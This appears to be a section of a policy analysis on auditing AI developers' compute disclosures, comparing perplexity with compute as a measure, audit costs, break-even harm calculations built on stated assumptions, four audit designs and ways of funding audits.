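The objection is weaker when the audit is checking a promised slowdown. An auditor can check whether a company has kept a promise to cap its research compute without knowing how capable its models are. The cap may still slow progress less than people hope, because researchers keep learning to do more with the same chips. One METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, believes that such efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

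### Measuring how well a model predicts

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by their results instead. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. At each step, the tester records the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction.

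Pachocki reports scores on OpenAI's own program code because the company relies on those scores most. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began producing important new results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further large changes at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they reach a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

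Using perplexity would address one weakness of compute as a measure. If a developer finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with half the operations, the model's FLOP count halves but its perplexity stays the same.

Perplexity also has large gaps, several of which Pachocki describes. It hardly reflects the gains from reasoning, because thinking step by step before answering doesn't make a model better at predicting ordinary text. Thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although it came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Some text is unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score may bring bigger gains in ability.

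Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Microsoft could compare one model, MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, but only because the model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test. Measuring error per byte of text instead of per token would remove the tokenization problem, but not the difference in test text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. It also reports that Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

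Perplexity would be easier to audit than training compute in one respect, because an auditor could measure it again at any time by running the saved model on secret text, while a finished run's compute exists only in records. The auditor would still have to check that the developer had handed over the right model. A developer facing a limit could submit an earlier version from partway through training to get a worse score. To check for this, the auditor would need some of the same job records used to verify compute, since they also show when the run ended.

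Perplexity is also known only once training is under way, whereas compute can be estimated in advance. A regulator could therefore use planned compute to decide which training runs to watch, then use perplexity and capability tests to decide what to do about the results.

### Would developers pay for audits unasked?

If a verified figure is valuable, developers might buy the audit themselves. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why. In a simple example, ten developers devote between 1% and 10% of their chips to safety work, one at each whole percentage, and customers will pay €1 million more for each percentage point. If nobody discloses, customers assume the average, 5.5%, so the company at 10% gains by proving its figure. Customers then expect only 5% from the rest, so the company at 9% proves its figure too. This process, which economists call unravelling,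 continues until only the company at 1% is left, and everyone can guess its figure from its silence.

The result depends on companies being unable to lie, which the auditor ensures, and on disclosure costing nothing. If an audit costs €2 million, the process stops after one company. The company at 6% gains €2.5 million by separating itself from the five below it, so it pays for an audit. The company at 5% would gain exactly €2 million, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to get one. Customers then know only that the five silent companies average 3%. A law that required audits would add information about those five, which have the lowest figures.

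Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. They would probably agree that more safety work is better, but a high compute total may please investors and also bring extra duties from regulators. A developer that doesn't disclose its total could be hiding a low figure from investors or a high one from regulators.

OpenAI's perplexity scores put pressure on other developers to disclose theirs. Microsoft published a comparable score, and thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that it was in a "quiet period" until 14 December and could face lawsuits over any new number. Its silence was therefore poor evidence that its score was embarrassing. No independent auditor had checked the scores that were published.

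OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Another company could reasonably decide the opposite. An audit that publishes only a conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would reveal less to rivals.

A larger problem is that most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its customers. In the ten-company example, customers pay for safety work because they value it. If customers get a tenth of the benefit and the public gets the rest, each percentage point adds only €100,000 in sales. Even the company at 10% would gain only €450,000 from proving its figure, so no company would buy a €2 million audit, even though the public might want all ten audited. Customers, insurers and investors therefore have little reason to pay for a check that mostly benefits other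 people.

### Where to spend the auditor's time

| Decision | What to verify | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether safety duties apply | Totals close to a threshold, before release | High if compute still separates risky models from others |
| Whether a company delayed a large run | A rough count of chips and large jobs | High if rivals or regulators rely on the delay |
| Whether a company has capped its research | The division of all its chips | Highest, but also the hardest to check |
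| What premium to charge | Compute, after a claim | Low |
| What a share is worth | Spending, already in the accounts | Low |
| When AI will reach some level | Typical totals and shares across the industry | Low for one model's total, moderate for the shares |

The most valuable check is therefore on how a company allocates its chips, which no law yet requires. The EU asks for each model's total compute, a figure that becomes less informative as training methods change. Verifying the allocation would be worth far more if companies made binding promises to slow down. Until they do, it would mainly help forecasters and give auditors practice for a time when more depends on the answer.

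## What audits cost, and four designs compared

No audit of a compute disclosure is publicly known, so there is no market price for one. The examples so far have mostly assumed a fee of €2 million. We can roughly check that figure against an official estimate of how long companies take to file such disclosures and against the budgets of organisations that evaluate AI models. The larger costs may be unbudgeted ones, such as a delayed release.

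### Filing a disclosure and checking it

The US Commerce Department estimated that a compute reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from the department, which expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

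If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year on reporting, which comes to $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, excluding any audit. The proposal and the executive order behind it are no longer active, but the estimate still shows that disclosure is cheap for companies of this size. Almost all the cost of an audit scheme would come from checking the disclosures.

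Checks in other fields vary widely in cost. Checking a Dutch plant's emissions report costs €7,700, while American companies' audit fees typically rose by $219,000 when they became subject to tests of their internal controls. A compute audit would probably cost more than either, because the auditor has to learn a system that no other company uses.

### What evaluators spend

The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, gives a rough price for specialist labour. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years and had raised $7.5 million by January. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, but an auditor would hire from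 much the same pool.

At that rate, $2 million would pay for about four people for a year, and $5 million for eleven. For comparison, the review of the Hugging Face attack took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, plus the time to analyse the records and write the report. A fee of €5 million therefore looks high for a routine audit, but it is reasonable for a first audit that includes a share of the cost of back-checks. The calculations below use that figure.

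METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At AVERI's cost per person, $71 million would pay for 50 people for about three years. Most of that money is already meant for other work, such as studying what AI agents can do on their own, so compute audits would have to compete for it.

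Public bodies' budgets differ widely. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received $10 million of the $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Auditing twenty developers once a year at €5 million each would cost €100 million, about ten times the American centre's budget.

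### Costs without an invoice

An auditor who reads a developer's job records learns how large its next model is and which methods it is trying. Nobody can estimate from experience how often compute auditors leak this information, but a firm that held the training records of several rival developers would be an attractive target for hackers.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe ways to limit the risk. A company can sort its information into tiers and show the most sensitive tier to only a few auditors. It can let them read files in a closed room, or limit how long and how fast they can retrieve data. These measures also slow the audit, and technical records are both the most sensitive information and the best evidence.

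For a large developer, delay could easily cost more than the auditor's fee. The example company with €40 billion in turnover would postpone about €5.5 million in revenue for each day an audit delayed a new model. If it lost those sales permanently, and half the revenue would have been profit, a one-day delay would cost it about €2.7 million. If the audit also carried a one in 200 chance of a leak that does €500 million of damage, the expected cost of a leak would be €2.5 million. The one-day delay and the leak risk would together cost about €5 million per audit. Both inputs are guesses, and the total overstates the loss to society to the extent that rivals gain the sales or the secrets.

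Gomez and colleagues rate several kinds of internal audit by cost and by the friction they add to model releases. They rate tests of a model's behaviour high on both, because these tests need scarce specialists and can directly delay a release. Audits of logging, access controls and monitoring are rated medium on both, since ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills and usually work outside the main release process. A compute audit resembles this second group, which is a reason to expect a delay of days rather than weeks. The ratings are judgements and include no monetary figures.

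Audits may also take people from other safety work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work on the most advanced AI at organisations that specialise in safety evaluation. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* reports a count of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four developers, though three of the four said the estimates were too low. Twenty audits that each took eleven person-years would occupy 220 people for a year.

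If half the €5 million fee paid for specialists whose safety research would have been worth twice their pay, the true cost of the audit would be €7.5 million. This loss is partly avoidable, because reconciling GPU-hours with cloud bills needs data engineers and accountants more than experts on dangerous capabilities. Kahn reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, wants to build teams from audit firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Kahn also notes that people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

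Finally, *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists damage to a company's reputation among the drawbacks of outside reviews. When the finding is correct, that damage is part of the penalty that deters lying. It is a drawback only when the auditor is wrong or readers misunderstand the report.

### The harm at which an audit breaks even

The formula for net value gives the smallest harm that makes an audit scheme worthwhile. Setting the net value to zero and solving for the harm H gives

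H* = (pc + s) / [q0 − q1(1 − pd)].

H* is the scheme's cost per disclosure divided by the reduction in the share of disclosures that stay false. The scheme is worth its cost if the average harm from an uncorrected misreport is greater than H*.

This example assumes that auditors check every disclosure (p = 1), that each audit costs €5 million, plus €5 million in side costs, and that 10% of disclosures would be false without audits. It also assumes that auditors expose 60% of false figures and that their presence cuts misreporting to 2%. The share of uncorrected false figures then falls from 10% to 0.8%, so the break-even harm is €10 million divided by 0.092, or about €109 million. These inputs are assumptions, not estimates from AI companies, so it matters how sensitive the result is to them.

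| Input | Base value | If more favourable | If less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cost (c) | €5 million | €2 million: H* = €76 million | €10 million: H* = €163 million |
| Side costs (s) | €5 million | None: H* = €54 million | €22 million: H* = €293 million |
| Misreporting without audits (q0) | 10% | 20%: H* = €54 million | 2%: H* = €543 million |
| Misreporting with audits (q1) | 2% | 0%: H* = €100 million | 10%: H* = €167 million |
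| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 90%: H* = €102 million | 20%: H* = €119 million |

In the row for q0, audits always remove four-fifths of the misreporting. The other rows change one input at a time.

Of the inputs, the misreporting rate without audits matters most and is the least known. If the true rate were 1%, the break-even harm would exceed €1 billion.

Side costs come second. The €22 million in the table covers a week's delay for the large developer plus the same risk of a leak. Justifying an honest audit takes almost three times as much harm if it delays every model by a week rather than a day.

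The detection rate appears to matter least only because the table holds q1 fixed. In practice, a low detection rate weakens deterrence. Even if an audit is certain and developers expect the maximum fine, auditors who expose 20% of false figures deter the €30 million lie only in companies with a turnover above €5 billion. At a 60% detection rate, that threshold falls to about €1.7 billion.

In the earlier example of safety duties, a developer that wrongly escaped them caused a net loss to society of €90 million. That is less than the €109 million needed to justify auditing every declaration of this kind on the base assumptions. Such audits would be justified if each cost €2 million.

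Starting the audit after the model's release also reduces its cost, because there is no delay and the only remaining side cost is the €2.5 million for leaks. Suppose all the harm from any lie has happened by then, so that catching it prevents nothing. The threat of a fine still reduces misreporting from 10% to 2%, and the scheme breaks even at €94 million. A later audit is therefore slightly better than an early one in this example, because deterrence produces most of the benefit. An early audit would be better for small developers that the fine can't deter.

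### Four designs

The simplest design is to rely on self-reports and penalties. It takes companies a few hundred hours a year, and whistleblowers or outside estimates might expose false reports. The 10% misreporting rate assumed above is the rate under this design, which is the baseline for the other three. Improving this design would make audits less valuable. If better protection for whistleblowers halved misreporting to 5%, and audits still removed four-fifths of what remained, the break-even harm for an audit would double to €217 million.

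Under the second design, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. This design is the quickest to start and is roughly what the White House accord calls for. Its weakness is a conflict of interest also found in financial auditing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will dry up.

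Suppose such an auditor exposes only 20% of false figures and misreporting falls only to 8%. The break-even harm rises to about €278 million. The second design's one defence is that lax audits may also be cheap. If this one cost €2 million and had no side costs, it would break even at €56 million of harm per misreport, and it would beat the stricter €10 million audit as long as that harm was below €143 million. But this assumes that a lax auditor still deters a fifth of would-be liars. The audit would have no benefit if developers knew that the auditor would find nothing.

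In the third design, a common fund assigns and pays the auditor, and a second team back-checks a sample of the work. The base case above, with 60% detection and 2% misreporting, represents this design. The assumed detection rate is lower than in the Gujarat trial because a back-checker can't measure a finished training run again. Even if an independent audit cost €3 million more than one the developer buys, the extra would be worth paying if a misreport did more than €54 million of harm.

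The weakness of a fund is that it covers only the developers that join. Suppose two of twenty developers would misreport, and one of them refuses to join. That developer can misreport as freely as before. Among the nineteen members, the misreporting rate without audits is only about 5%, and the break-even harm rises to €207 million.

The main argument for the fourth design, inspection by a public authority, is that it does not require the developer's consent. The European Commission can already demand records. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, on which the Commerce Department based its proposal, lets the president authorise inspections of a company's books and premises for national defence. A public authority can also impose sanctions directly on the basis of its findings.

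The authority may not be able to hire the staff. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical people, but the American centre's budget would cover only two audits at €5 million each. If an authority short of specialists exposed 40% of false figures and misreporting fell to 5%, the break-even harm would be €143 million. Inspectors may also face political pressure to go easy on a national champion or to pursue a company the government dislikes.

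| Design | Detection rate | Misreporting that remains | Break-even harm | Net value per disclosure if a misreport does €200 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports with penalties | No audits | 10% | None | €0 (baseline) |
| Auditor chosen and paid by the developer | 20% | 8% | €278 million | −€2.8 million |
| Auditor assigned and paid by a fund | 60% | 2% | €109 million | €8.4 million |
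| Public inspection, well staffed | 60% | 2% | €109 million | €8.4 million |
| Public inspection, short of specialists | 40% | 5% | €143 million | €4.0 million |

The figures for a fund and a well-staffed authority are identical because they use the same assumptions, as no evidence shows which would be better at auditing compute. The two could also work together, with the authority using its powers to obtain the records and the fund paying outside specialists to examine them.

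### Fewer full audits

Any of these auditors can save money by checking only some developers. If a fund's auditors picked one developer in five at random, the fee and side costs would average €2 million per disclosure instead of €10 million. The break-even harm would fall to €24 million if misreporting still fell to 2%. That is plausible for developers with a turnover of €10 billion or more, because an audit rate of 17% is enough to deter them if they expect the maximum fine. Where the fine is too small to deter anyone, auditing fewer developers reduces the benefit and the cost by the same proportion, so the break-even harm is €167 million at any audit rate.

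Targeted audits suit those smaller developers better, because an audit prompted by suspicion is more likely to find something, but they miss developers that have learnt to avoid suspicion. Random audits also help to measure the misreporting rate, though slowly. If auditors expose 60% of false figures, about 49 random audits would have to find no false figures before a regulator could rule out a 10% misreporting rate at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about two and a half years if twenty developers were each audited once a year.

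A desk check can help auditors choose which developers to audit in full. Suppose a desk check costs €100,000, and half of all false figures are large lies while the other half are small ones. The check flags almost all the large lies and, as in the earlier example, 13% of the small ones. It also flags 2.5% of honest developers. Every flagged developer then gets a full audit, as does a random tenth of the rest.

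They would fully audit about 17% of developers but examine 60% of the false declarations. The cost per declaration, including side costs, would fall from €10 million to about €1.8 million. Even if the scheme deterred nobody, it would break even at a net harm of about €50 million, compared with €167 million for full audits of everyone. It would therefore be worth its cost in the earlier example of safety duties, where the net harm was €90 million.

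A developer that knows the test can misstate its figures only slightly. If all misstatements were small, the break-even harm would rise to about €109 million, still lower than without the desk check. The larger obstacle is that the Commission would first need the model's size, training data and chip use from every developer, including those that say they are below the threshold.

### Publication, fees and honest mistakes

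Publishing the results would let customers and rival developers act on them and would add to the penalty. The small company in the earlier examples, whose fine can't exceed €15 million, would be deterred if it were certain to be audited and exposure cost it another €35 million in business. But publishing an exact compute total would also show competitors how efficiently a developer trains its models.

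Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. For a compute total, the public summary could be limited to which side of the threshold the figure is on, how far off the auditor's estimate could be, and which records the auditor was refused. For a promised research cap, outsiders would also need to know whether the company kept to it. None of this requires publishing the number of chips.

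A flat fee would burden small developers most, and Brundage and colleagues worry that startups unable to manage even a basic audit might give up launching products. Scaling the fee to a developer's size would prevent this, but size shouldn't be measured by declared compute, because that would give developers another reason to understate it. Turnover and capital spending are safer measures because financial auditors already check them. However, the largest developers would then pay for many audits besides their own and might expect influence in return.

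Developers also need some protection when a figure they reported in good faith turns out to be wrong. Without it, staff will be reluctant to show an auditor anything untidy, and companies may spend heavily on lawyers to defend small errors. The Commerce Department's proposal would have given companies 14 days to resubmit an incomplete filing. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without being able to influence its conclusions.

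If a developer can correct its figure without penalty after learning that it will be audited, it risks nothing by misreporting. Audits then no longer deter misreporting, and the break-even harm rises from €109 million to €167 million. A developer should therefore be able to correct a figure without penalty only until the auditor announces whom it will audit. After that, the fine can depend on the size of the error and the state of the developer's records.

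Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who make honest mistakes, provided they act in good faith and follow established practice. They make the protection conditional because complete immunity would give auditors less reason to be careful.

### A levy or a pool

The third design needs funding, and today's sources are makeshift. METR relies on donations, and AI companies give it free access to their models. According to its donation page, METR does not accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. AVERI does accept them from employees who are not executives, Kahn reports. Donations allow evaluators to avoid charging the companies they assess, but a few large grants can determine how much evaluation takes place. In October 2024, for example, a group of philanthropic funders committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation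 RAND (2024).

CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay directly for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic cited the urgency of the work as its reason for paying directly, but said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would raise $100 million a year from $200 billion of spending. That is roughly enough for twenty full audits at €5 million each, or for covering far more developers if desk checks come first. The fund's income would grow with the industry. They also propose letting philanthropists add to the fund, giving assessors a protected way to report interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate.

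Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene its founding members and provide the initial funding. This would be quick, but the Forum favours a narrow way of counting compute, and it should not be able to choose auditors who share that view. They would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors that pool resources can face antitrust problems.

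Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work as other possible payers. They see insurers as natural clients for an auditor because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. That argument is stronger for tests of a model's behaviour than for checks of its compute total, because an insurer can infer little about future claims from the total. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment arrangement, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

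For compute audits, the choice between a voluntary pool and a compulsory levy matters more than the rate. A pool could begin within months and test the procedures on willing companies. A levy needs legislation, and lawmakers would have to decide which companies owe it. If they used a compute threshold, a developer could avoid both the levy and the audit by underreporting its compute. A levy on capital spending or turnover would at least make that developer pay, and the fund could then include it when randomly selecting companies to audit, even if it claimed to be below the threshold.
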